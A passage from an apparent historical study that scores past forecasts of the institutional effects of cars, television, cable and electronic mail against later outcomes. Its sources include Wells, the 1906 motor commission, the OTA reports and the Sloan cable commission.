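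People who recommend a change may help to bring it about, so a recommendation differs from a forecast. The commissioners probably deserve credit both for recognising the need for a road fund and for influencing its design. Their advice on speed had less effect. They proposed abolishing the national limit of 20 miles an hour and letting local authorities set a limit of 12 in towns and at dangerous places (The Spectator, 1906). But in 1919 a minister told Parliament that his department had prepared no bill to carry out the commission's recommendations (Hansard, 1919). The national limit lasted until 1930, and new arterial roads such as the Great West Road opened under it (*To the Limit*). Local control could also produce very low limits, such as the original six miles an hour in Holderness, New Hampshire, which the journalist Frederick Lewis Allen (1952) remembered in *The Big Change*.

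The commission's clearest mistake was deciding that a national system of driving tests was neither desirable nor necessary for public safety. It believed that accidents rarely came from incompetence and more often from the overconfidence or recklessness of skilled drivers. When a member of Parliament complained that no other country licensed drivers without proof of fitness, the minister, John Burns, answered by citing the commission's paragraphs (Hansard, May 1909). He cited them again in 1911, telling Parliament that "it is the too clever driver who runs into other people" (Hansard, 1911). Taxi and omnibus drivers already had to pass a severe test.

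The commissioners' view of accidents was reasonable, and a test can't cure recklessness. But their judgement helped to delay the driving test, since ministers used it for years to turn down requests for one. The number of drivers kept growing, and in 1934 accidents on British roads killed 7,343 people. Parliament passed a law that year, and the test became compulsory in June 1935, according to Autocar's *Celebrating 80 years of the driving test*. Motoring organisations fought it vigorously, as the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV notes.

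### *Recent Social Trends*, 1933

President Herbert Hoover appointed a group of social scientists, the President's Research Committee on Social Trends, in 1929 to describe how American life was changing. The economist Wesley Mitchell chaired it, and William Ogburn, who had coined the term "cultural lag", directed the research. The committee published *Recent Social Trends in the United States* in two volumes in 1933.

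Ogburn began with an invention, listed its uses, and then traced the further changes that each use caused. He applied this method to radio in the committee's report, according to the biographical essay *William Fielding Ogburn*. He liked to speculate about how the tin can might have helped lower the birth rate, but he thought an invention's influence weakened with each step. Coates's television chain, published nearly forty years later, does not allow for this weakening.

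The committee's main institutional finding about the automobile was that it had created a new kind of community, which the committee called "metropolitanism". In the passage Irrante quotes, the committee said the car had brought formerly independent towns and villages into "the enlarged city complex". Local institutions divided the work among themselves, so people might shop, work and see a doctor in different places. The committee thought this had become the pattern throughout the country, even far from any large city.

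Wells had forecast much of this, but the committee could measure it. By 1933 Ford had been selling the Model T and its successors for a quarter of a century. In 1930 Americans owned 23 million cars, half of them in rural areas. Irrante's account of the countryside fits the committee's description: small crossroads villages lost their shops and services to larger ones, and schools, health care and the post moved too.

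His evidence also corrects Wells's assumption that people would use higher speeds to live and travel farther away. Surveys of villages in 28 states between 1924 and 1930 found that, for two-thirds of them, the area served had not grown by even two square miles. Rural families mostly drove to places within the old range of a horse and wagon, but went every few weeks instead of once or twice a year. These more frequent trips were enough to put the smallest villages out of business.

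The change the committee described was far from finished when it wrote. The Census Bureau counted about 108,600 school districts in 1942 and 13,500 in 2002. Buses and better roads let one school serve a wider area, though reformers had wanted larger schools in any case and state governments paid districts to merge. Over the same period, special districts, which provide a single service such as water or fire protection, increased in number from about 8,300 to 35,100. Few metropolitan areas acquired a single government, although they had become single communities for their residents.

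The National Academies panel quoted a darker account of the same process, in which firms and better-off residents used cars to leave the old cities, while poverty and housing restrictions kept many Black Americans behind, far from the new jobs. Wells had expected types of people to separate, but mainly by taste, with horse lovers in one suburb and gardeners in another.

### The OTA's report, 1979

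The fourth study is *Changes in the Future Use and Characteristics of the Automobile Transportation System* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Warren Magnuson, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, requested it, and the OTA's board authorised it in 1976. Two contractors, SRI International and a team led by System Design Concepts, did much of the analysis. The advisory panel included people from General Motors, Ford, the car workers' union, the insurer GEICO and the Center for Auto Safety. A separate volume covered public participation.

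The staff's definition was almost as wide as the Academy's, and included repair, fuel, insurance, policing and traffic management. They sorted the issues into energy, environment, safety, mobility, and cost and capital. They then projected a "Base Case" to 2000, assuming no change in federal policy, and compared possible new policies with it.

This design is useful for a legislature because it separates the effect of a new law from what would have happened anyway. But a baseline that holds policy constant can't predict a change in the law. The OTA's table of existing laws included the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which Congress introduced to save fuel and repealed in 1995.

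The report's figures for the late 1970s are the baseline for judging the change by 2000. The later figures come from the Federal Highway Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

| Measure | Late 1970s, as the OTA reported it | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger cars | over 100 million | 134 million |
| Miles driven in them each year | over 1 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Deaths in motor vehicle crashes | nearly 48,000 (1977) | about 41,900 |
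| Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | 3.3 (1977) | 1.5 |

Americans drove about 2.75 trillion miles in 2000, in all vehicles. At the 1977 death rate, about 90,000 people would have died on the roads that year, more than twice the actual number. Seat-belt laws, airbags, better roads and better emergency care all helped lower the death rate, so we can't credit any one institution with the whole difference.

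The first two rows also understate the growth in personal driving because the OTA concentrated on passenger cars. By 2000 Americans also had 79 million pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles, which they drove another 0.9 trillion miles. Federal fuel rules were looser for these vehicles, which is one reason manufacturers sold so many.

The OTA thought the country had 25 to 50 years to find alternatives to petroleum, if estimates of world reserves were right, and that petrol prices would rise throughout that period. In 2000 nearly all American cars still ran on petroleum, and petrol cost less after inflation than in 1978. Oil companies had found more reserves than the estimates allowed for. Like the population planners of 1935, the OTA had plainly stated the condition on which its forecast depended.

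It did better in its chapter on cost and capital, which raised the question of what role the federal government should play in the car industry and suggested that this could become a major issue. Within a year Congress had approved $1.5 billion in loan guarantees to save Chrysler from bankruptcy. The chapter was too cautious to count as a firm prediction, but it identified the institution that came under pressure.

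### Scoring the shifts

The table gives one score for each shift. If a document only described a change already under way, it gets no score for that change, because there was no forecast to test.

| Institutional shift | Earliest treatment in the four documents | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes and services spread into suburbs | Wells, 1901 | Widespread by the 1920s | Foreseen |
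| Separate roads for fast motor traffic | Wells, 1901 | Britain's first motorway opened in 1958 | Wrong timing |
| Private companies own the new roads | Wells, 1901 | Governments built most of them | Wrong direction |
| Car taxes pay for roads | Commission, 1906 | British fund from 1909 | Foreseen |
| Britain ends its 20 mph limit | Commission, 1906 | Parliament acted in 1930 | Wrong timing |
| No general driving test | Commission, 1906 | Compulsory test from 1935 | Wrong direction |
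| Specially trained traffic police | Commission, 1906, as an idea worth attention | California set up a state highway patrol in 1929 | Foreseen, weakly |
| Consolidation of schools and village services | Committee, 1933 | Already under way, and continued for decades | Described, not forecast |
| Compulsory insurance | Absent from the commission's reported recommendations | Massachusetts 1927, Britain 1930 | Missed in 1906 |
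| Buying on credit | Absent from Wells's chapters on roads and cities | General Motors opened its finance company in 1919 | Missed in 1901 |
| Police power to search cars | Absent from the same chapters | US Supreme Court ruling, 1925 | Missed in 1901 |
| Federal safety standards for cars | OTA, 1979 | Congress acted in 1966 | Described, not forecast |

These forecasts only partly fit Wise's finding that people predict machines better than their effects. Wells was right about suburbs sixty years before most English motorways existed, because suburbs depended largely on speed and distance, and he could calculate both. The commission was right about taxes because people were already arguing over who should pay for roads.

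The shifts that forecasters missed generally depended on something besides the car. Police searches are the clearest example. In 1921 federal agents stopped George Carroll's car on a Michigan highway, cut open the seat and found whisky. Such a search would usually have required a warrant, but in *Carroll v. United States* (1925) the Supreme Court ruled that officers with good reason to suspect a car could search it without one, because the driver might be gone before a judge could sign. The case depended on both the car and Prohibition, which began in 1920. A forecaster who started from the car alone in 1901 had little chance of foreseeing the ruling. The Academy's panel saw this weakness in assessments of single technologies.

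Car loans depended on mass production. Wells pictured prosperous households of the future with at least £400 a year, and such people could buy a car outright. Irrante recounts that by the 1920s the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd were finding families in an Indiana town who would mortgage their homes or go without food before giving up the car. General Motors had set up a company to lend buyers the money, and rival lenders followed.

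The commission's silence on insurance probably has a similar explanation. In 1906 most car owners were rich enough to pay for the injuries they caused. After the First World War many more people drove, including some with neither insurance nor money, and British judges complained that the injured were winning damages they could not collect. Parliament made insurance against injuring other people compulsory in 1930. The problem arose because there were many more drivers, so nobody had seen it in 1906.

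Federal safety regulation took the longest. The first national conference on street and highway safety met in Washington in 1924 and discussed traffic control, road construction, driver education and vehicle design. The OTA found that three decades of further conferences produced little federal action. Congress passed the two main safety laws in 1966, and by 1979 the government had more than fifty standards for vehicles. Experts knew about the deaths throughout the forty-two years between the conference and the laws, but no federal institution had the power to act on them.

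## Television and cable: the 1937 federal report and the 1971 cable commission

Four years after *Recent Social Trends*, William Ogburn directed another federal study, the National Resources Committee's *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), which looked ahead to the likely social effects of new inventions, including television. The report ran to 450,000 words, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*, and President Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise down the Potomac. In 1971 a commission funded by the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation assessed cable television. By then the results of broadcast television were plain, and many people hoped cable would do better.

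### From inventions to effects

The National Resources Committee was a New Deal planning body. Its technology subcommittee wanted planners to study thirteen inventions at once. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a syndicated newspaper feature about the report, lists them:

- the mechanical cotton picker
- air conditioning
- plastics
- the photoelectric cell
- artificial fibres made from cellulose
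- synthetic rubber
- prefabricated houses
- television
- facsimile transmission, which sends printed pages by radio or wire
- the automobile trailer
- petrol made from coal
- aircraft that could climb and land steeply
- tray agriculture, which grows crops without soil

Ogburn traced the effects of these inventions as he had for radio, and the cotton picker is the clearest example. The machine would replace farm workers, and the surplus labour of the South might "flood the northern and western cities". Farm tenancy would change, the effect on Black Americans might be catastrophic, and the political system of the southern states might change greatly. The report asked whether governments would plan and act in time.

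Most of this happened. Millions of Black Americans left the South between 1940 and 1970, and southern politics changed profoundly. But the committee probably gave the mechanical cotton picker too much credit for the shift. Machines picked only about 8 per cent of American cotton in 1950, after more than a million people had already left, so wartime jobs and northern wages must explain much of the early movement.

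The subcommittee also tried to estimate how much warning planners would have. It looked at nineteen inventions voted the most useful of those introduced between 1888 and 1913. On average, 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use. Commercial success took another 14 years and important use another 12, for a total of 50 years.

For television, the date predicted by an average lag of fifty years depends on the starting point. Counting from Paul Nipkow's 1884 patent for a scanning disc gives 1934, which is too early. Counting from Philo Farnsworth's first electronic transmission in 1927 gives 1977, which is much too late, because more than half of American homes had a set by 1954. An average lag is a poor guide to any one invention when the user can choose between start dates 43 years apart.

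Planners had about ten years between the 1937 federal report and the television boom. In January 1937 the engineers of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, thought television was still not ready for national service, according to the Heinl Report (1937), a radio trade newsletter. Commercial broadcasting began on 1 July 1941, and the boom came after the war, in 1947 (Udelson, 1982, *The Great Television Race*). The federal report had proposed a permanent board to watch for new inventions and coordinate the country's planning boards. Congress abolished the committee's successor in 1943, so no such board existed when the boom came.

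### What people expected of television

According to the newspaper feature, television might place theatres in millions of homes and, together with talking pictures and talking books, might radically affect schools. It would also increase the already "astounding possibilities of propaganda" on a public that was none too critical. The committee expected telephone wires, rather than television, to threaten the printed newspaper, because they might one day record bulletins and even whole newspapers in homes and offices.

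Other writers had already covered much of this ground. *The Outlook for Television* (1932) ends with short forecasts by well-known people. Bruce Barton wrote about advertising and publications, the inventor Lee de Forest about the home and the theatre, and Colonel Theodore Roosevelt, the former president's son, about politics. Others wrote about education, religion, war and the cinema. In 1912 S. C. Gilfillan, who later worked with Ogburn, predicted in *The Future Home Theater* that most American homes would have a wired home theatre by 1930. So it was fairly easy to name the institutions that television would affect, because radio and film had already affected most of them, but harder to say how each would change.

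In 1945 it was uncertain even whether television would carry advertising. The American Historical Association's *What Is the Future of Television?* (1945), a discussion pamphlet for soldiers, described a future in which children demanded the cod-liver oil they had seen on the screen, but it also raised the question of whether television might carry no advertising.

### Television's effects on other institutions

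By the trade's rough estimates, Americans bought about 90 million cinema tickets a week in 1946 and 40 million in 1960. Television probably explains only part of the fall, since the estimate was already down to 60 million by 1950, when only 9 per cent of households had a set. Families with young children had moved to suburbs far from the old cinemas, and a 1948 Supreme Court ruling had made the big studios give up their theatres. However, early sets were concentrated in the large cities, where cinemas earned much of their money, so the national 9 per cent understates the competition from television.

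In February 1957 the film trade was divided over television. The Journal of the SMPTE (1957), published for film and television engineers, reported a fear that selling old films to television had put the film industry on the way to oblivion, but also an opinion that television was now "on the defensive". The studios survived by making television programmes.

**Magazines and newspapers.** By the mid-1950s advertisers were spending more on television than on magazines. *Collier's* closed in 1957, the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1969, *Look* in 1971 and the weekly *Life* in 1972. *Look* and *Life* each still sold more than five million copies, which suggests that they lost advertisers more than readers. Their publishers had also sold subscriptions too cheaply, and postal rates were rising. Special-interest magazines did well. *The Age of Television* (Bogart, 1956) begins with figures on the postwar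 growth of magazines and daily newspapers. The number of daily newspapers hardly changed between 1950 and 1970, but sales fell from about 1.2 copies per household to about one.

**Schools.** Radio had already given reason to doubt that television would transform teaching. Many universities had started radio stations with high hopes but struggled to attract large audiences, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Predictions for Educational TV in the 1930s*. In 1952 the FCC reserved 242 television channels for education. The schools of Washington County, Maryland, began teaching by closed-circuit television in 1956, with help from the Ford Foundation. Few districts followed their example for long, and most children went on learning from a teacher in a classroom.

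Children's viewing at home is a separate question. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared American cities that received television at different dates. In 2008 they estimated that an extra year of television before school age raised test scores in adolescence by 0.02 standard deviations. An effect that small is hard to reconcile with either the hopes or the fears of the 1930s.

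**Political parties.** Dwight Eisenhower's campaign bought short television advertisements in 1952. The same year, Senator Estes Kefauver, who had become famous through televised hearings on organised crime, won most of the Democratic primaries, but the party's convention nominated Adlai Stevenson.

Party leaders kept that power for another sixteen years. Hubert Humphrey won the Democratic nomination in 1968 without campaigning in a single primary, although almost every home had a television by then. The party rewrote its rules after 1968, and the number of Democratic primaries had roughly doubled by 1980. Television made it possible for a candidate to win without the party's leaders, and viewers' anger at the scenes in Chicago in 1968 added to the pressure for reform, but the decision moved to voters because the party changed its rules. The dates therefore support a weaker claim than the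 one in *Media and the American Mind* (Czitrom, 1982), which calls television the "chief determinant of the parameters of contemporary politics".

Gentzkow also used the different dates at which television arrived to study turnout. In 2006 he estimated that television caused between a quarter and a half of the fall in American turnout since the 1950s, probably because viewers gave up newspapers and radio, which covered politics more fully. His comparison deals fairly well with the objection that national turnout was higher in 1960 than in 1948, before most people had a set, because education and incomes were rising over the same years and would have raised turnout everywhere.

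### Who would control the new medium

NBC, CBS and ABC came to dominate American television, partly because of federal regulation. In the mid-1970s they drew about nine-tenths of the evening audience. In 1952 the FCC published a plan that gave most cities no more than three stations on the VHF channels, which every set could receive. A fourth network, DuMont, could not find enough stations and shut down within a few years. The plan also opened many UHF channels, but most sets could not receive them until Congress required manufacturers to build in UHF reception, from 1964.

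Some people were asking about control well before then. In *Television*, Waldrop (1938) warned the public about monopoly in the new medium. George Henry Payne, a member of the FCC, wrote in the book's introduction that most of the story was news to at least one commissioner. He also described a Harvard professor's worry that a message of hatred could reach thirty million homes at once with no chance of reply. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which owned NBC, wrote of "the promise of intercity networks" in its annual report for 1938, according to its *Pioneering in Television* (1946). The broadcaster H. V. Kaltenborn wrote in the *American Television Directory* (1946) that television could become a great social force only if those who controlled it had a proper sense of responsibility.

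Ogburn could easily leave this question out because his method never required him to know who held the licence or who paid for the programmes. He could correctly say that television would bring drama and propaganda into the home, whoever owned it, but not how many people would get to choose what was broadcast. That depended on frequency plans, advertising contracts and the ambitions of firms such as RCA.

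A short newspaper feature is good evidence of what the committee expected but much weaker evidence of what it overlooked, so the "missed" scores for television are less certain than the others.

| Institutional shift | The 1937 expectation | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama moves from the theatre to the home | Theatres in millions of homes | Nearly nine in ten homes had a set by 1960 | Foreseen |
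| Politicians persuade through the screen | More propaganda | Television advertisements from 1952 | Foreseen, weakly |
| Newspapers arrive electronically | Telephone wires record them at home | Printed papers held on until the internet | Right function but wrong technology |
| Schools change radically | Television and talking pictures affect teaching | Classroom teaching stayed much as it was | Wrong direction |
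| Voters replace party leaders in choosing nominees | None in the feature | Mostly after 1968, through new rules | Missed |
| Three networks dominate | None in the feature | Settled by the mid-1950s | Missed |

Ogburn became more cautious about facsimile newspapers. In 1947 he wrote that the printed paper was a cheap substitute for them, and that farmers, whose papers came late, might want a receiver but might prefer to spend the money on other things (Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*). Pool found that most forecasts of the telephone lacked this kind of market analysis.

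### The hopes for cable

Cable television began around 1950 as a way to bring broadcasts to towns with poor reception. A company put up a tall aerial and ran coaxial cable from it to people's homes. The cable could carry far more channels than the airwaves, and could also carry a signal back from the home. By the late 1960s reformers saw cable as a way round the three networks. They had already tried to weaken the networks by adding UHF channels, according to The New York Review of Books.

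The Sloan Foundation set up the Sloan Commission on Cable Communications in June 1970 and called it the foundation's first venture into technology assessment. In its 1971 report, *On the Cable: The Television of Abundance*, the commission expected cable to reach 40 to 60 per cent of American homes by the end of the decade. It also studied whether cable's income could subsidise public channels, who should be allowed to own the systems, and whether cable should be a common carrier, which must serve all customers on equal terms, as the telephone company did (Levin, *Television's Second Chance*, 1973).

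On that last question, two of its advisers firmly favoured a contract carrier system, in which the owner of the wires leases time on them to others. Pool and Alexander (1971), in *Politics in a Wired Nation*, believed this would make broadcast time most freely available, particularly for politics. Ithiel de Sola Pool had declined to answer his own question about privacy three years earlier.

Enthusiasts of the period went further, expecting cable to make information and education cheap and plentiful, relieve loneliness and give ordinary people a say in government. Bagdikian (1971) wrote in *The Information Machines* that after forty years of collecting advertising dollars, television would have its final impact in education, community development, politics and commerce.

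Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, were more interested in what would make cable grow. Johnson (1970), in *The Future of Cable Television*, a study for the Ford Foundation, recommended letting cable companies import distant stations freely if they paid for the programmes. Park (1971), in *Prospects for Cable in the 100 Largest Television Markets*, used data from 63 systems to model how many households would subscribe. He concluded that the FCC's proposed rules would start cable's growth in the big cities, but that more was needed to sustain it.

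### Why cable succeeded as a business

Cable grew, but later than the Sloan Commission expected. About a fifth of homes with television had it in 1980, and more than half by 1988. *The Blue Sky Dialectic* (Lytel, 1989), a master's thesis at Ithaca College, contrasts cable's success with the failure of its two-way services. Cable had 14,000 subscribers in 1950 and 45 million by the late 1980s. Revenues rose from $2.3 billion in 1980 to $11.4 billion in 1987, and an index of cable companies' shares rose 31-fold between 1974 and 1980. Lytel concludes that the interactive services "were left on the drawing boards".

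One of several reasons he gives is that a service for exchanging messages is useless until many people have joined, whereas a person can buy a refrigerator without caring whether the neighbours have one. Somebody must design the equipment, create the services and sign up the users at about the same time. A single company did all three for the American telephone, and it still took more than two generations. Cable belonged to many companies, which had built their systems to send broadcasts in one direction.

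Government's powers were too scattered for it to do the coordinating. In 1972 the FCC issued rules that required new cable systems in the larger markets to be able to carry two-way signals and to provide access channels for the public. Congress had never clearly given the commission authority over cable, partly because the commission had opposed a bill to do so in 1960, so it had to argue that regulating cable was ancillary to regulating broadcasting. In 1976 a federal appeals court rejected this argument as it applied to two-way services other than video, and in 1979 the Supreme Court struck down the access rules.

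Competition for city franchises, which gave companies the right to lay cable in a city's streets, revived the idea of interactive cable. Companies promised interactive services to win the big franchises, and Warner's QUBE, which opened in Columbus, Ohio, in 1977 and let viewers answer questions by pressing buttons, became the model for these promises. The companies lost interest once they had the contracts. The Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984 then reduced the cities' power over them, and Lytel found that nearly all development of interactive cable ended. He describes the history as a cycle of hope and disappointment that repeated several times, each time with better equipment.

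Viewers may not have wanted these services. Lytel accepts that the reformers had no evidence of demand to match the proven demand for entertainment. He also reviews earlier work by Kent Webb, who found that two-way capability had no effect on demand for cable, and by Kenneth Laudon, who found that interactive services failed to attract subscribers. But small trials of a communication service are a poor test of demand, since the people in them have few others to communicate with. The evidence shows that no company could have made money quickly from interactive cable, but not that the public would have refused a complete network.

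From the late 1990s, cable companies rebuilt their systems to carry internet traffic, and their wires became one of the main ways Americans went online. The reformers were right that the cable into the home would carry signals both ways, but they were about twenty-five years early.

Don LeDuc, a scholar of broadcasting law, made a better short-range forecast in 1973. He thought interactive services were more than a decade away and the "lowest common denominator" of mass entertainment was already taking root. Unlike the enthusiasts, who had studied what the cable could do, he had studied what the companies and the FCC had an interest in doing.

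### Who was to pay for the public channels

A public channel needs cameras, a studio and staff every year, and these do not come with the channel itself. The Citizens League (1972), a civic group in Minnesota, recognized this early. Its cable plan concluded that public programming needed support, that there were no minimum standards for franchises, and that only state legislation and leadership from the governor could fix these problems. The Sloan Commission examined whether cable's profits could pay for public channels, but neither the commission nor the foundation could make a company or a city pay.

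The 1984 law left the matter to local bargaining. A city could require channels for public, educational and government use, and could charge the company up to 5 per cent of its revenue, but it did not have to spend that money on programmes. Some cities built busy community studios, others put the fee into their general budgets, and many asked for no channels. The law also barred governments from regulating cable as a common carrier, which ruled out the kind of system Pool and Alexander had wanted.

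The media scholar Thomas Streeter explains why so many people accepted the promises without settling these points. According to Lytel, he traced the enthusiasm of around 1970 to five groups: the cable industry, economists, liberal elites, officials and progressives who wanted more democratic media. Talk of a new technology let them agree in public even though they wanted different things. Only the industry got what it wanted, but Streeter does not conclude that it manipulated the others.

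| Claim about cable | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 per cent of homes by the end of the 1970s | About a fifth in 1980, over half by 1988 | Wrong timing |
| Many more channels, serving narrower tastes | News, sport, music and other channels spread after 1975, and the three networks lost viewers | Foreseen |
| Community channels in every system | Present in some cities and absent in many | Foreseen, in part |
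| Cable's income pays for public programmes | Optional, and left to each city | Wrong direction |
| Two-way services in the home | Failed in the 1980s, then arrived with the internet | Wrong timing |
| Wider participation in politics | Laudon found a minimal effect by 1984 | Wrong direction |
| Owners lease their channels to all comers | Owners chose most channels and bought shares in many | Wrong direction |

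C-SPAN, the best-known public service on American cable, came from the cable companies themselves, and no law requires them to carry it. It began showing the debates of the House of Representatives in 1979, and the companies have paid for it ever since with a few cents a month from each subscriber's bill. It gave them a good reputation in Washington.

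## Electronic mail: the 1982 assessment of the US Postal Service

Post offices count their mail every year, so forecasts of mail volume are unusually easy to check. OTA's *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service* (1982) assessed for Congress how electronic messages might affect the United States Postal Service (USPS), and gave figures for mail volume, postage and jobs as far as 2000. Its advisory panel included Ithiel de Sola Pool, who had already written about the future of computers and cable and the history of the telephone.

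### Earlier warnings

Congress had heard similar warnings in 1977. That April, a federal Commission on Postal Service concluded that the loss of mail to electronic communication would be a major threat to the Service's basic business. Studies from that year projected that total mail volume might begin to fall by the early 1980s, but it kept growing.

In April 1978 auditors at GAO, then the General Accounting Office, estimated that electronic systems might eventually divert 20 to 50 per cent of first-class mail, the class that carries letters, bills and cheques. GAO (1978) expected the greatest effect on orders, invoices, bills and payments, which made up about 70 per cent of the class. The estimate gave no date, so it is hard to score. First-class volume fell by 59 per cent between its peak in 2001 and 2025, more than the top of GAO's range, but recessions contributed to the decline as well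 as electronic diversion.

Three years later, in *Implications of Electronic Mail for the Postal Service's Work Force* (1981), GAO expected that electronic mail could significantly reduce the workforce by 2000, most of all if private firms offered the service and the Postal Service did not. It thought retirements and ordinary departures would make major layoffs unnecessary, since the Service had already shed almost 53,000 work-years that way since 1971. The Postmaster General called the projections "guesstimates". GAO admitted that nobody could predict the effect with certainty, but thought its figures gave Congress a useful framework.

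### How the substitution model worked

A substitution model treats a new technology as replacing an old one along a curve. OTA's version allowed for three replacements. In hybrid mail, the sender transmits a message electronically and the Postal Service prints and delivers it on paper. Western Union's Mailgram, which carried about 40 million messages in 1980, already worked this way. All-electronic mail goes straight to the recipient's screen or printer. Electronic payments can remove a bill or a cheque. The Postal Service would still deliver hybrid mail but would lose the delivery work for the other two.

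The calculation is easiest to follow for one kind of mail, the bills that organisations send to households:

1. **Starting volume.** OTA began with 93.3 billion pieces of mail in 1977, divided by content and by whether households or organisations sent and received them. Bills to households came to 8.9 billion.
2. **Growth.** It assumed that mail would grow by 2 per cent a year without electronic competition, the average since 1900. That gives 14.0 billion bills in 2000.
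3. **Ceiling.** It judged how much of each kind of mail could ever go electronically. Electronic payment could replace at most 90 per cent of bills and all cheques. Screens could take only 30 per cent of advertising to homes, and merchandise had to travel physically. Overall, about two-thirds of the mail was vulnerable.
4. **Adoption.** It chose the year in which each technology would reach 5 per cent of its ceiling and a rate of early growth, then drew an S-shaped curve. Electronic payment would start in 1985 and reach 51 per cent of its ceiling by 2000.
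5. **Subtraction.** Electronic payment removes 6.5 billion of the 14.0 billion bills. All-electronic delivery takes another 2.1 billion and hybrid mail 4.6 billion, which leaves about 0.8 billion ordinary paper bills.
6. **Adjustment.** OTA added up the results for every kind of mail and raised them all by 10 per cent, because actual mail had outgrown the assumed 2 per cent between 1977 and 1981.

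The curve is a logistic function. If *s* is the year in which a technology reaches 5 per cent of its ceiling and *a* is its early growth rate, the share of the ceiling it reaches by year *t* is 1 / (1 + 19e^(−*a*(*t* − *s*))). With *a* at 0.2, the technology takes about 20 years to go from 5 to 75 per cent, and with *a* at 0.4 it takes about ten. The result depends heavily on the start date, which OTA had to guess for technologies that hardly anyone yet used at home.

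### The projections and the record

OTA concluded that mail volume would probably peak within ten years and fall below the 1981 level of 110 billion pieces sometime in the 1990s. It expected the Postal Service to handle between 70 and 110 billion pieces in 2000 "under any plausible scenario". USPS's *Pieces of Mail Handled, Number of Post Offices, Income, and Expenses* (2026) gives the official counts, which can be compared with OTA's main projection, the base case.

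| Year | OTA's base case (billion pieces) | Actual (billion pieces) | Actual as a multiple of the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 115.7 | 140.1 | 1.2 |
| 1990 | 118.2 | 166.3 | 1.4 |
| 1995 | 106.2 | 180.7 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 88.5 | 207.9 | 2.3 |

The definitions of mail volume match closely. Both columns cover every class of mail, and OTA's figures include the printed output of hybrid mail, which the Postal Service would have counted as ordinary pieces. OTA's 1981 figure of 110 billion is the official 110.1 billion, rounded.

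The projection was already off by a fifth in 1985. Mail volume peaked at 213.1 billion pieces in 2006, 14 years after the end of OTA's ten-year period. It was 112.5 billion in 2024 and 108.7 billion in 2025, the first year below the 1981 level. In OTA's base case, volume fell below that level in the mid-1990s, about thirty years too early.

OTA made a similar error with first-class mail, projecting 44.9 billion pieces for 2000. USPS (2026) records 103.5 billion that year, a peak of 103.7 billion in 2001 and 44.4 billion in 2024. The definitions differ slightly, as OTA's baseline included about 4 billion pieces of official government mail and the Service's figures since 2008 leave out first-class parcels and international items. Neither difference is close in size to the gap of 59 billion pieces in 2000.

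OTA expected first-class mail to make up 51 per cent of total volume in 2000, and it made up 50 per cent. The projection was close only by accident, because first-class volume and total volume were both more than twice what OTA had projected.

OTA did better on the speed of the decline. In its base case, mail volume falls by 25 per cent in the ten years after the projected peak. Actual volume fell by 28 per cent in the ten years after 2006, partly because of the severe recession of 2007 to 2009.

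### Jobs

OTA counted 667,000 postal workers in 1980 and expected 20 to 25 per cent fewer by 2000, or roughly 500,000 to 530,000. USPS employed 901,238 people in 2000, 35 per cent more than in 1980.

OTA's figure of 667,000 employees included part-time and casual staff, so it should be compared with the total for 2000, which includes 113,700 people without career status. USPS's *Number of Postal Employees Since 1926* gives lower figures because it counts only full-time staff until 1983 and only career staff from 1984. That change in definition accounts for most of an apparent one-year jump from 547,000 to 673,000. As a cross-check, FRED's *Employment for Transportation and Warehousing*, a federal series on postal jobs, gives 885,600 for 2000.

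Almost all of this error came from OTA's forecast of mail volume, which was far too low. OTA treated 39 per cent of postal labour as fixed, because carriers must visit every address however few letters they bring. It assumed that the other 61 per cent would rise and fall with volume, less a productivity gain of 1.5 per cent a year. With the actual volume for 2000, the same equation gives about 851,000 workers, within 6 per cent of the real total.

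The cuts came later, when career employment fell 38 per cent, from 787,538 in 2000 to 488,300 in 2014. It then rose to 531,261 by 2025. OTA had expected clerks and mail handlers to lose the most jobs, with about 204,000 of them left in 2000, but the Service still had almost 343,000 career clerks and mail handlers that year.

### Why the volume forecast failed

OTA's figures allow a rough division of the gap in 2000 between two errors. Its model implied about 160 billion pieces that year without electronic competition, and OTA then subtracted about 71 billion for messages and payments that would bypass the post. The actual total was 208 billion, so the forecast would have been 48 billion too low even if it had assumed no electronic diversion.

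**Economic growth.** OTA worked during a recession and thought 3 per cent annual growth in mail somewhat optimistic, although mail had grown by an average of 4.2 per cent a year between 1977 and 1981. The 10 per cent adjustment corrected the starting level for those years but did not change the growth rate. From 1981 to 2000, mail volume grew by 3.4 per cent a year, even after any losses to electronic rivals. In total it rose by 89 per cent, while the American economy grew by about 90 per cent after inflation.

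Third-class mail, which was mostly advertising, rose from about 30 billion pieces in 1980 to about 90 billion in 2000. Computers helped advertisers keep mailing lists and sort envelopes in the order carriers needed, which earned them postal discounts. OTA considered whether electronic systems might generate new mail, and ran its model assuming that each hybrid message would create a second one. But it did not apply the idea to ordinary paper mail, which computers also made cheaper to produce.

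Advertising accounts for only part of the error in OTA's projection. First-class mail also grew by 69 per cent between 1981 and 2000, and it exceeded its projected volume by as much as all the other classes combined.

**Households.** OTA relied partly on industry forecasts of 33 million home computers by 1990. The Census Bureau found computers in 15 per cent of homes in 1989, about 14 million households, and in 51 per cent in 2000. OTA noted that an electronic letter between two homes needs a terminal at each end, so if half of all households have one, only a quarter of household pairs can write to each other this way. It also expected people to want paper copies of their bills for tax and other records. It slowed the curves to allow for these obstacles, but not by nearly enough.

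The Service carried only a few billion parcels in 2000, so they explain little of the forecast error for that year. They matter more for recent totals, because online shopping had raised the number to about 7 billion by 2024. Without parcels, total mail volume would probably have dropped below its 1981 level a year or two sooner. OTA had described the Service's parcel business as declining, with United Parcel Service, a private carrier, having taken 77 per cent of the market by 1977.

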